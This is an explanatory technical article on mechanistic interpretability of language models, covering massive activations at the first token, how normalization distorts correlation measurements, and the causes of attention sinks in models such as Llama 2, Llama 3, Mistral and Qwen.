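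It is safest to measure each effect twice, once with the normalization scale frozen and once with it free to change. Stolfo and colleagues divide the frozen-scale effect by the full effect and subtract the result from 1, which gives the share of the effect that depends on the scale. This share is near zero for a typical neuron in GPT-2's last layer, so it hardly matters which measurement a researcher reports there. When the share is large, reporting either measurement alone will mislead readers.

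## Massive activations at the first token in Llama and other language models

In GPT-2, the normalization scale is similar at most tokens but much larger at the first. The same is true of Llama 2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. In Llama 2 7B, two of the 4,096 coordinates account for nearly all of the difference. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found values above 2,000 in these coordinates, while the median magnitude in the residual stream is about 0.2. They called such values massive activations.

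A value counts as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median or more. Very few values qualify. When Llama 2 7B processed a short text, only four of the about 40,000 values in a layer were massive, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Massive values appear in the same coordinates whatever the text, but the coordinates and the affected tokens differ between models.

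| Model | Coordinates | Largest magnitude | Median | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622 | 0.2 | First token; first period or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264 | 0.4 | First token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100 | 0.3 | First token; punctuation; some words such as "and" and "of" |

In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear all at once in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. Their values hardly depend on the text. Over 100 long texts, the largest in magnitude averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and the second largest averaged −1,507 with a standard deviation of 83.

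Massive activations differ from outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues used an earlier definition of outlier dimensions and found 10 in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these dimensions had massive activations.

### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

To test whether the values matter, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote them only in the layer where they first appear and ran the rest of the model as usual. They measured perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss) and accuracy on five sets of questions.

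Setting the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. In the 13B model, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of values of median size did no harm. Setting the massive activations to their averages over other texts did almost no harm, and the 7B model's perplexity stayed at 5.47 while its accuracy fell only to 68.94 percent.

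The trained model therefore depends on large values in these places, but not measurably on how they vary. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias, the constant that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. If the two coordinates are correlated because of their values at these tokens, the correlation has almost nothing to do with what the text says.

### One layer adds the values and another cancels them

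Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the extreme values through Llama 2 7B by separating what each attention or feed-forward layer adds from the running total, called the residual stream. The feed-forward part of layer 2 writes them. Later layers add amounts that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the extreme values stay in the residual stream. The feed-forward part of layer 31 then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, and the total returns to normal.

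*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had already reported traces of this in the weights, where the feed-forward output matrices contain extreme entries in layer 2 and the last two layers. An, Zhao and colleagues describe the cancellation as gradual, while Sun, Canziani and colleagues call it abrupt, but the papers agree on where it happens.

Massive activations start in slightly later layers in larger models. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) traced them to layer 2 of Llama 3 8B, layer 4 of the 70B model and layer 6 of the 405B model. In each model, the extreme values appear first in the feed-forward neurons, and the output matrix then writes them to the residual stream. Oh and colleagues zeroed all incoming weights of the five neurons with the largest values in the 8B model. These weights are about 0.0005 percent of the model's parameters,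 but average perplexity on three datasets rose from 8.2 to 122.7. When they instead kept those five neurons and zeroed the incoming weights of all the others in that layer, perplexity rose only to 21.0.

### The quadratic amplifier

A feed-forward layer in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. Let $h$ be the normalized vector of a token. Neuron $i$ takes the dot products of $h$ with two learned vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, passes the first through a function called SiLU, and multiplies the results. The output in coordinate $k$ is a weighted sum over neurons:

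$$F(h)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot h)\,(u_i \cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

SiLU returns almost exactly $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, and almost zero when $x$ is large and negative. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that at tokens with massive activations, SiLU changes the list of values $g_i \cdot h$ in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B only slightly. Replacing SiLU(x) with $x$ gives

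$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_i w_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot h)(u_i \cdot h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top.$$

Only the symmetric part of this matrix, $S_k = (U_k + U_k^\top)/2$, affects the result, because the rest contributes exactly zero to $h^\top U_k h$. A symmetric matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each by its own factor, the eigenvalue. For the coordinates that become massive, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than all the others. If $s$ is its eigenvector, with length 1, then

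$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2.$$

RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, once the learned gains have been folded into the next matrices. With $\theta$ as the angle between $s$ and $h$, the dot product is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and so

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

The paper prints this last step as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$. That must be a slip, because it leaves out the square on the projection that appears one line earlier. With $d = 4096$, raising the cosine between a token and $s$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the output from 41 to 1,024 times $\lambda_k$, a factor of 25. The printed formula would give a factor of 5.

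The massive coordinates also share nearly the same $s$. Certain neurons may explain this, because they have unusually large output weights to these coordinates and their two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, are almost parallel. If one such neuron dominates, $U_k$ is close to $w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top$ for every massive coordinate $k$, so the direction is the same for all of them and only the factor $w_{ki}$ differs.

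A token's alignment with $s$ is therefore a common cause of coordinates 1415 and 2533, affecting them with fixed strengths and opposite signs. If this is right, the ratio of their values should be constant. The figures from 2024 are consistent with this, since the standard deviation of each of the two largest values is 5.5 percent of its mean, as it would be if a single varying factor multiplied both.

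### Why almost any token triggers it in first position

Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the start of an input. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there. The share was at least 98.4 percent in all seven Llama and Qwen models they tested. The same tokens rarely developed massive activations later in the input, so the effect depends on a token's position and hardly at all on its meaning.

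The first token can attend only to itself. Softmax over a single score always gives a weight of 1, so an attention layer multiplies the token's normalized vector by a fixed matrix, which is the same for every text. At later positions, the output also depends on the preceding words. Llama's method of encoding position affects only the attention scores, so a first token differs from the same token elsewhere only because it has no earlier tokens to attend to. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the fixed matrix turns first tokens toward $s$, and the feed-forward part of layer 2 then produces the massive activations.

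This is incomplete, because a fixed matrix doesn't normally send 32,000 different vectors in one direction. It can if nearly all of them share a component that the matrix enlarges. The exceptions suggest there is such a component, since most are rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their vectors have barely moved from their random initial values.

Periods and line breaks also develop massive activations, but through a different mechanism. Their vectors align with the gains of RMSNorm, which makes them unusually long after normalization, and in the early layers many heads at these tokens attend mostly to the token itself. This makes their situation nearly the same as that of a first token, which can attend only to itself.

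Massive activations do not always appear at the first token. When Oh and colleagues gave Mistral 7B a text without its usual beginning-of-sequence marker, the massive activations appeared at the first period instead. With the marker at the start, they appeared at the marker and not at the period. When the marker came after the period, they appeared at both. Mistral apparently responds to the marker itself, whereas Llama 2 responds to the first position, whatever token occupies it. Anyone who plans to discard the first token therefore needs to know which kind of model they have.

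### Normalization turns these tokens into the same vector

A vector with 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest of magnitude 3, has a root mean square of 15.9. RMSNorm divides by this value, so the 1,000 becomes 63 and the other coordinates shrink to a magnitude of about 0.19. Without the large coordinate, they would have magnitude 1.

In Llama 2 7B, the average values of 2,557 and −1,507 give a root mean square of at least 46. Normalization turns them into about 55 and −33, and turns an ordinary value of 0.2 into 0.004. If two tokens have massive values of different sizes but nearly the same ratio, those values will be nearly the same after normalization. For example, if one token has 2,622 and −1,547 and another has 802 and −477, the first pair becomes 55.1 and −32.5 and the second becomes 55.0 and −32.7.

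Later layers therefore receive nearly the same input from every such token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared these tokens with one another in Llama 2 7B. Their vectors pointed in varied directions before the amplifying layer, but their cosine similarities were close to 1 after it. A researcher who used the first token's vector to represent a text would find that all texts are nearly identical. (The constant vector also gives attention heads a fixed target, which is one source of attention sinks.)

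Setting the two massive values to zero also complicates the experiment, because it shrinks the normalization scale as well as removing a constant. If the other coordinates at that token have a typical size of 0.5, the scale falls from about 46 to 0.5, and everything else in the normalized vector grows about 90-fold. The first token's own content, previously barely detectable in later layers, now reaches them at full strength, which may cause some of the collapse. Setting the values to their means leaves the scale almost unchanged, so it is a cleaner test of whether their variation matters.

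### One token in 128

One extreme token in a thousand was enough to give two independent coordinates a correlation of 0.91. First tokens can be much more common than that. In texts of 128 tokens, they make up a fraction $p = 1/128$ of all tokens. If two independent coordinates with a variance of 1 are both 100 higher there, the shift adds $p(1-p) \times 100^2 = 77.5$ to the variance of each coordinate and the same amount to their covariance, so the correlation over all tokens is

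$$r = \frac{77.5}{1 + 77.5} = 0.99.$$

The correlation depends on the length of the texts, which is an arbitrary choice. With 4,096 tokens per text, the same two coordinates correlate at 0.71. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, would be about 0.02 for the short texts, because it counts the first token's value only as the highest, however large it is.

Real massive activations are much larger. If coordinates 1415 and 2533 take their average values at the first token and vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 everywhere else, their correlation is −0.9997 even in texts of 4,096 tokens. If the first "." token has values of 802 and −477, the correlation is still −0.997 after the first token is dropped. It is therefore safer to exclude tokens by the size of their activations than by their position.

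Measuring after normalization only partly helps. The two values are then 55 and −33 instead of thousands, but they are still large compared with ordinary coordinates, which have a standard deviation of about 1. The correlation weakens to −0.30 in the long texts but is still −0.92 in texts of 128 tokens.

### One layer and one coordinate

Three papers from 2026 disagree about exactly what causes a massive activation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace it to one layer per model, which they call the Massive Emergence Layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7. They attribute the activation to both the feed-forward weights and the gains of the RMSNorm just before them. At layer 7 the first token's values are concentrated in coordinates with large gains, so after RMSNorm its vector has a much larger norm than those of other tokens. The feed-forward weights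 then amplify it.

This is closer to the account by Sun, Canziani and colleagues than it looks, because they fold the gains into the feed-forward matrices, so their direction $s$ already includes the gains' influence. The two accounts conflict slightly on the number of layers, since theirs lists two amplifying layers for Qwen2.5 7B. They also trained a model from scratch with attention layers in place of all feed-forward layers. It still developed values of up to 637, built up over several layers, compared with 3,818 in the standard design. Most current models produce massive activations through a single feed-forward layer, but other designs can produce them too.

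In October, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a sharper challenge in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They argue that a single coordinate of the feed-forward input, which they call the gating channel, controls the outcome. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is coordinate 894. When they fed the model five random tokens, the coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 at the others. Every other coordinate of the first token stayed below 2 in magnitude.

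They then bypassed the text and fed the layer random vectors drawn from a distribution with occasional large values. Moving the largest value to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

Mao and colleagues also checked the quadratic amplifier's assumption that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. They compared the vector of values $g_i \cdot h$ at the first token before and after SiLU. If the assumption held, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be close to 1.

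| Model | Amplifying layer | Gating channel | Sign | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | + | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 2 | 717 | + | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | + | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ 32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the assumption approximately holds in only one of the six models, Llama 2 7B, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues used to derive it. But the test covers all the neurons in the layer, and Mao and colleagues' own derivation shows that the amplifier depends on only a few. If one input coordinate has a very large value $x$, SiLU reduces negative gate values to almost zero and leaves positive ones almost unchanged. The output then grows as $x^2$ times a fixed vector, which a few columns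 of the output matrix determine. In Llama 3.2 1B, a single column supplies 99.98 percent of the squared weight. The growth is still quadratic, and the trigger direction is now close to a single coordinate axis.

The two accounts differ on whether sign matters. A pure quadratic amplifier would respond equally to 25 and −25, because their squares are equal. When Mao and colleagues set coordinate 894 of the first token to each value in ordinary sentences, massive activations appeared at 25 but not at −25, so the quadratic formula holds for only one sign.

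The same experiment is evidence against the idea that one coordinate controls the mechanism. To check whether the mechanism still worked, Mao and colleagues measured the average attention the first token received in the next layer. It stayed near 0.89 as they lowered the coordinate from 8.8 to −2.5, which is below its value at any of the ordinary tokens in their example. It dropped to 0.46 only when the coordinate was −7.5 or lower. If the mechanism needed a large value in coordinate 894, lowering it to zero should have reduced this attention, so other coordinates must be able to keep the mechanism going. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that explaining some models may require several channels.

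### Function or artifact

Researchers also dispute whether massive activations do anything useful or are a side effect of the architecture. This dispute often conflates whether a trained model relies on them with whether a model must develop them to work well. The experiment with zeros shows that Llama 2 relies on them, but most of the evidence suggests that a model can work well without developing them.

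Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each attention head, which gave the heads a constant to use. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations in 7-billion-parameter models by changing the normalization, without increasing perplexity, and regard the activations as an artifact. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimizer, and which lacked the usual outliers. Trained models also differ in how much they rely on massive activations. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) notes that Owen and colleagues suppressed them in several models and that this did not always damage the models.

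Shi and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B can largely adapt to losing the first token's input to attention. They blanked coordinates of that input from the emergence layer on, starting with those that have the largest gains. Blanking a tenth of the coordinates barely changed average accuracy on five benchmarks, which went from 64.4 to 64.9 percent. Blanking all of them cut accuracy to 37.9 percent, but fine-tuning the model with all of them blanked raised it to 62.2 percent.

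Researchers who think massive activations serve a function mostly propose different ones. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) argues that the constant vector lets an attention head do nothing by attending to a token that contributes almost no information. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that massive activations serve a function in training. When many later tokens attend to the first one, their gradients all flow back to it, and at the input to attention its gradient is typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens. RMSNorm divides gradients by the normalization scale during the backward pass, so a huge activation shrinks them. When Chen and colleagues artificially weakened those gradients during training, the massive activations largely disappeared, even in a control that altered only the backward pass. This is the best-supported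 functional account, and it also explains why models can do without massive activations if something else limits the gradients.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested the view that massive activations are an artifact of using a single residual stream for both intermediate work and prediction. It built models with two streams, one for intermediate work and a protected one from which the model reads its prediction. If the artifact view were right, the protected stream should have had no massive activations, but it developed an outlier that was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average. Vemula concludes that models need the feature, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The outlier may have been copied from the working stream, because the map between the streams starts out as a plain copy and the outlier sits in the same coordinate,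 number 22, in both. Averaged over tokens, that coordinate was also only 7 times the median in the protected stream, compared with 28 times in the standard model. The standard model's outlier was itself no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was hardly a massive activation as the term was used in 2024.

The newest proposal is that massive activations protect a network against small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) reason that a very large value moves a vector far from the points at which neurons switch on or off, so a small disturbance switches fewer of them. An attack on a small GPT left 59 percent of its predictions unchanged, but only 2 percent after they zeroed the four largest activations. Zeroing four random activations made little difference.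 But zeroing the largest ones also changes the normalization scale, and it cut the model's ordinary accuracy from 63 to 26 percent, so the loss of robustness may be part of more general damage.

More surprisingly, they found that massive activations also develop in a convolutional image classifier and in a simple feed-forward network with residual connections. Neither network uses attention, so attention heads and the gradients that flow back through them cannot explain every case.

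## Attention sinks and the reading of attention maps

The first token's nearly constant vector also attracts attention. In a typical layer of Llama 3 8B, at least 85 percent of the heads give the first token an average of 30 percent or more of their attention, although this token is usually a marker with no content. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. It appears on an attention map as a strong vertical stripe, which looks much the same in heads that do different things.

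Gu, Pang and colleagues, in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the two usual measures. The sink score of token $k$ in one head is the average weight that the tokens of a text give it. The sink rate is the share of heads, in a layer or a whole model, whose sink score reaches a threshold, usually 0.3:

$$\text{score}_k^{(h)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} w_{tk}^{(h)}, \qquad \text{rate}_k = \frac{1}{H}\,\#\{h : \text{score}_k^{(h)} \geq 0.3\}.$$

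Here $w_{tk}^{(h)}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $k$ in head $h$, $T$ is the length of the text and $H$ is the number of heads. The score depends on the length of the text, so sink rates are comparable only between texts of similar length. A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token a score of 0.21 in a text of 16 tokens, because early tokens have few others to attend to, but only 0.07 in a text of 64.

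### Attention that has to go somewhere

The dot product of the receiving token's query vector and the source token's key vector gives an attention score. Each source token also has a value vector, and the head's output is the weighted average $\sum_j w_j v_j$ of these values.

Many heads are useful at only some tokens. A head that copies repeated names has nothing to add at most tokens, and its best output there would be zero. But softmax weights must sum to 1, so the head always outputs a weighted average of value vectors. It can bring its output close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on a token with a very short value vector, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the first token as having such a vector.

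*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves a version of this argument for one task. The model must return the average of all earlier tokens when a trigger token appears, and output zero otherwise. Softmax attention needs a sink to do this, but attention that replaces softmax with an unnormalized ReLU (which sets negative scores to zero) does not. Gu and colleagues had found the same thing in ordinary language models. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each source its own weight between 0 and 1, no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters.

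Attention sinks may also help keep tokens' vectors distinct. Attention averages tokens together, and doing so in layer after layer can make their vectors too alike. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* summarizes an account by Barbero and colleagues in which sinks protect long texts from this over-mixing.

To absorb so much attention, the first token needs a far higher score than the rest. Against 1,000 other tokens with scores of 0, it needs a score of 6.9 to take half the attention and 9.1 to take 90 percent. Its constant vector makes this easy to arrange. In Llama 2 7B, the two massive coordinates outweigh all the others after normalization, so the first token's key is roughly

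$$k \approx 55\, r_{1415} - 33\, r_{2533},$$

where $r_i$ is row $i$ of the head's key matrix, with the RMSNorm gains folded in. This vector hardly depends on the text, so a head can learn to aim its queries at it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in sink heads the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens. In heads without a sink, both kinds of key are about equally far away. Length is not what makes the score high. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is much shorter than other keys but makes a small angle with the queries.

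### The shared factor 1 − a

Suppose the sink takes a share $a$ of a token's attention, and let $p_j$ be the weights that the other tokens would have if the sink were absent. Softmax then gives each of them

$$w_j = (1-a)\,p_j.$$

If $a$ is 0.9 and four other tokens have $p_j$ of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If $a$ falls to 0.5, all four weights grow fivefold, to 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, although the $p_j$ have not changed.

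The factor $1-a$ is a multiplicative common cause. In an example with 100 source tokens, the $p_j$ have a standard deviation of half their mean and vary independently of $a$. They are almost uncorrelated with each other (−0.01, because they must sum to 1). But if $a$ is 0.9 for half of the receiving tokens and 0.5 for the other half, any two of the weights $(1-a)p_j$ correlate at 0.55. Grouping source tokens by how their attention rises and falls together would then give one large group, which reflects only how much attention the head places outside the sink.

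The share $a$ varies in practice. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that produced strong and weak sinks in Pythia 410M and found that the differences were mostly in the middle and last layers. Heads in these layers are often idle on one text and active on another.

Dividing each weight by $1-a$ removes the factor exactly. The ratio of two weights, $w_i/w_j$, doesn't contain it in the first place.

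### Similar maps, different functions

A sink also distorts comparisons between heads, even when $a$ never varies. Suppose that two heads each give the sink 0.9 and that one puts the remaining 0.1 on the subject of the sentence, the other on the verb. The cosine similarity of their weights is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} = 0.99.$$

When both heads give the sink a share $a = 0.5$ of their attention, their cosine similarity is 0.5, and without the sink it is 0. Subtracting the mean weight hardly helps, since the Pearson correlation over 100 source tokens is still 0.99 when $a = 0.9$. The sink can also make similar heads look different. Two heads that both attend to the subject have a cosine similarity of only 0.22 if one has a sink share of 0.9 and the other 0.1.

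Ablations confirm that the size of the stripe is an unreliable guide to what a head does. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing heads with high sink scores made very little difference. But *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studied models that take in sound and video as well as text, found heads with similarly high sink scores where removing one improved performance and removing another reduced it. A model can often do without a head that has a high sink score, but researchers have to remove the head to know.

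Correcting an attention map by deleting the sink and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 can mislead, as *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) shows. The study concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Researchers use these models' attention maps to see which part of an image an answer draws on. A few image tokens act as sinks, much as high-norm patches do in vision transformers. At the layer where these sinks are strongest, they receive 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supply only 3 to 16 percent of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors are small.

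The study removed these sinks by editing their keys along a single direction, so that softmax redistributed their weight. Before the edit, the most-attended image token never lay in the region the question was about. Afterwards it did on 16 to 72 percent of images, depending on the model, even though the region had gained no attention. The freed weight had gone to the sink in the text, whose share of the question's attention rose by 0.10 to 0.21 in the four models with image sinks and full attention. Forcing the weight back onto the image raised attention to the relevant region by up to 2.6 times and left accuracy unchanged.

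Rescaling therefore fairly represents how a head weights the other tokens relative to each other, but it is a poor guide to how much those weights matter. If $a$ is 0.99, rescaling multiplies the remaining weights by 100, and a head that contributes almost nothing looks as active as any other. It is better to report $a$ next to the rescaled map and to multiply each weight by the length of its value vector. If a sink with a weight of 0.9 has a value vector only a twentieth as long as the others, its share of the summed products is 31 percent.

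### Do massive activations cause sinks?

The strongest evidence that massive values cause attention sinks comes from Llama 3 8B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted what an early feed-forward layer adds to the first token's vector. That vector normally grows to about a hundred times the length of the others, but after the deletion it stayed within a factor of two of their length, and the sink rate fell from 85–100 percent to zero. The deletion removed everything the layer added at that token, not just the massive values. In Pythia 410M they also capped the massive values directly, and sinks were generally weaker with lower caps, though the trend was not very regular. They report that sinks persisted in some models after such ablations.

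Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, usually on 100 billion tokens, and changed one design choice at a time. The standard design, pre-norm, normalizes the input to each layer. Sandwich normalization also normalizes each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much any layer can add. Another variant, QKNorm, normalizes only the queries and keys instead of the whole input. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so the coordinates share no divisor.

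| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm, 32 heads with 128 dimensions) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 8 dimensions per head | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
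| Gate on each head, fixed after training | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training loss only on positions after 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Massive activations are not necessary for sinks. With QKNorm, the largest activation is below 100, the threshold for a massive activation, but the sink rate is nearly unchanged. With DynamicTanh, activations are 25 times smaller than in the standard model and sinks are more common. Massive activations aren't sufficient either, because the model trained only on later positions has activations ten times larger than the standard model's and far fewer sinks. Doubling the training data raised the sink rate to 63.3 percent while the largest activation fell to 1,848.

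Sinks depended much more on the number of dimensions per head and on how much the model was trained to predict from short contexts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that a small head has too few dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from ordinary keys. The sink rate was only 11.0 percent with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each, which have the same total number of dimensions as the standard model, so a smaller total doesn't explain the drop. Training on short contexts may matter because sink heads, apart from the sink itself, attend mostly to nearby tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggest that the sink lets these heads avoid attending to distant text that would not help.

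These results don't contradict the ablation in Llama 3, because a trained model can rely on something it could have learned to do without. Llama 3 learned its key matrices while the first token always had the same few enormous coordinates, so without those coordinates the first token's key no longer matches the queries. A model that never had massive activations learns other weights, which can pick out the first token in some other way.

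*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's attention sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward layer's effect on the position signal, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. But each of them is missing from some other architectures that still have sinks.

During training, the influence may even run from sinks to massive activations. When Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients that flow back to the first token, massive activations largely disappeared, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that the sinks persisted. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that the two usually occur together because a sink keeps ordinary tokens from mixing with one another, while massive activations keep the sink's own content from mixing into those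 tokens. In the paper's experiments, removing the sink token's value vector brought sinks back even with massive activations completely suppressed.

### The causal mask

Something also has to single out the first token. One candidate is the rotary position embedding (RoPE), used in most current models, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Ruscio (2025) argues that the first token becomes a stable target because RoPE leaves it unrotated. But RoPE makes attention scores depend on position only through the distance between two tokens, so an unrotated key has no special advantage.

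The other candidate is the causal mask, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested both candidates in five models, using 64-token Wikipedia passages without a beginning-of-sequence marker. To test RoPE, they rotated the first token's key as if it were at a randomly chosen later position. To test the mask, they forced token 16 to attend only to itself in every layer, as the first token must. The table shows sink rates.

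| Model | First token: normal | First token: random rotation | Token 16: normal | Token 16: attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 93% | 1% | 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 92% | 91% | 0% | 74% |
| Qwen2 7B | 82% | 79% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia 1B | 73% | 75% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 15% | 4% | 15% |

Changing the rotation made little difference, except in Mistral, where the sink grew. Forcing token 16 to attend to itself turned it into a strong sink in four of the models. Doing this in only the first three layers produced at least 90 percent of the full effect. Mistral barely has a sink without its marker, which fits the earlier evidence that it responds to the marker more than to the position.

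The forced token also developed massive activations. The causal mask is therefore a common cause of massive activations and sinks, so finding both at the first token is weak evidence that either causes the other. The order in which they appear also differs between models. When Kiya and colleagues moved the marker to position 16, Llama 2 7B developed massive activations there in layer 2 and a sink in layer 3, whereas in Mistral the sink appeared first.

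They think the key property of such a token is that it receives only its own value, with no others mixed in. To produce this state without changing the attention weights, they fed the models one token repeated 64 times, so every average of values equaled that token's value. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position, but no sink formed, because no token stood out. Putting one different token near the start brought the sink back, and massive activations appeared only at positions before the mixing began. The pattern was clear in three of the five models and weaker or less consistent in Mistral and Pythia.

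In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise trace the sink to a two-block circuit that arises from causal attention alone and needs no meaningful content. They also found that methods that make the sink form earlier in training improve the model.

This is the best available explanation for models with RoPE and a causal mask. It doesn't cover GPT-2, whose sink depends partly on the position signal, and it can't explain the sinks in diffusion language models, which fill in a text in any order and generally let tokens attend in both directions. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that these sinks are often at punctuation and that some move during generation. Even for causal models, Kiya and colleagues leave open whether sinks that arise naturally at later tokens have the same origin.

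### Gated and sparse attention

If a sink is a way to switch a head off, a head with a built-in switch should not need a sink. Gated attention provides such a switch by multiplying the head's output by a number, usually between 0 and 1, computed from the token's current vector. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments, adding this gate to each head cut the sink rate from 46.0 to 6.4 percent and the largest activation to 186, with the same perplexity. Gates that were the same for every token or depended only on position had little effect on sinks, so the gate has to respond to what the head is currently processing.

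However, the drop in the sink rate overstates the change. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) inserted an end-of-sequence marker at various places in a text. The marker became the strongest sink in 88 to 95 percent of cases without gates and in 71 to 99 percent with them, so gating left the sink largely where it was. But the attention it received fell by a factor of 2.8 to 5.4. A head that gave its sink 0.8 of its attention without gates would give it between 0.15 and 0.29 with gates. That is below the threshold of 0.3, so the head would no longer count towards the sink rate even though it still has a sink.

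Some gates shrink the largest activations but hardly affect sinks. In the small models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate cut the largest activations from 74.9 to 36.2, while attention to the sink fell by 17 percent, which is within the variation between training runs. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125 but left 29.7 percent of attention on the first token. A researcher comparing attention maps should therefore measure $a$ in a gated model too.

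In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-2 a separate on-off switch for every pair of tokens in every head, then trained it to use as few connections as possible while keeping its loss at 3.50, compared with 3.48 originally. Only 0.22 percent of the connections stayed on. In the original model, attention to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high, but in the sparse model it is mostly confined to the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 on (counting the first layer as layer 0).

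The switch acts after softmax, so the weights it lets through no longer have to sum to 1, and a head can output nothing without a sink. Softmax still runs first, and the first token may still absorb weight that the switch then discards.

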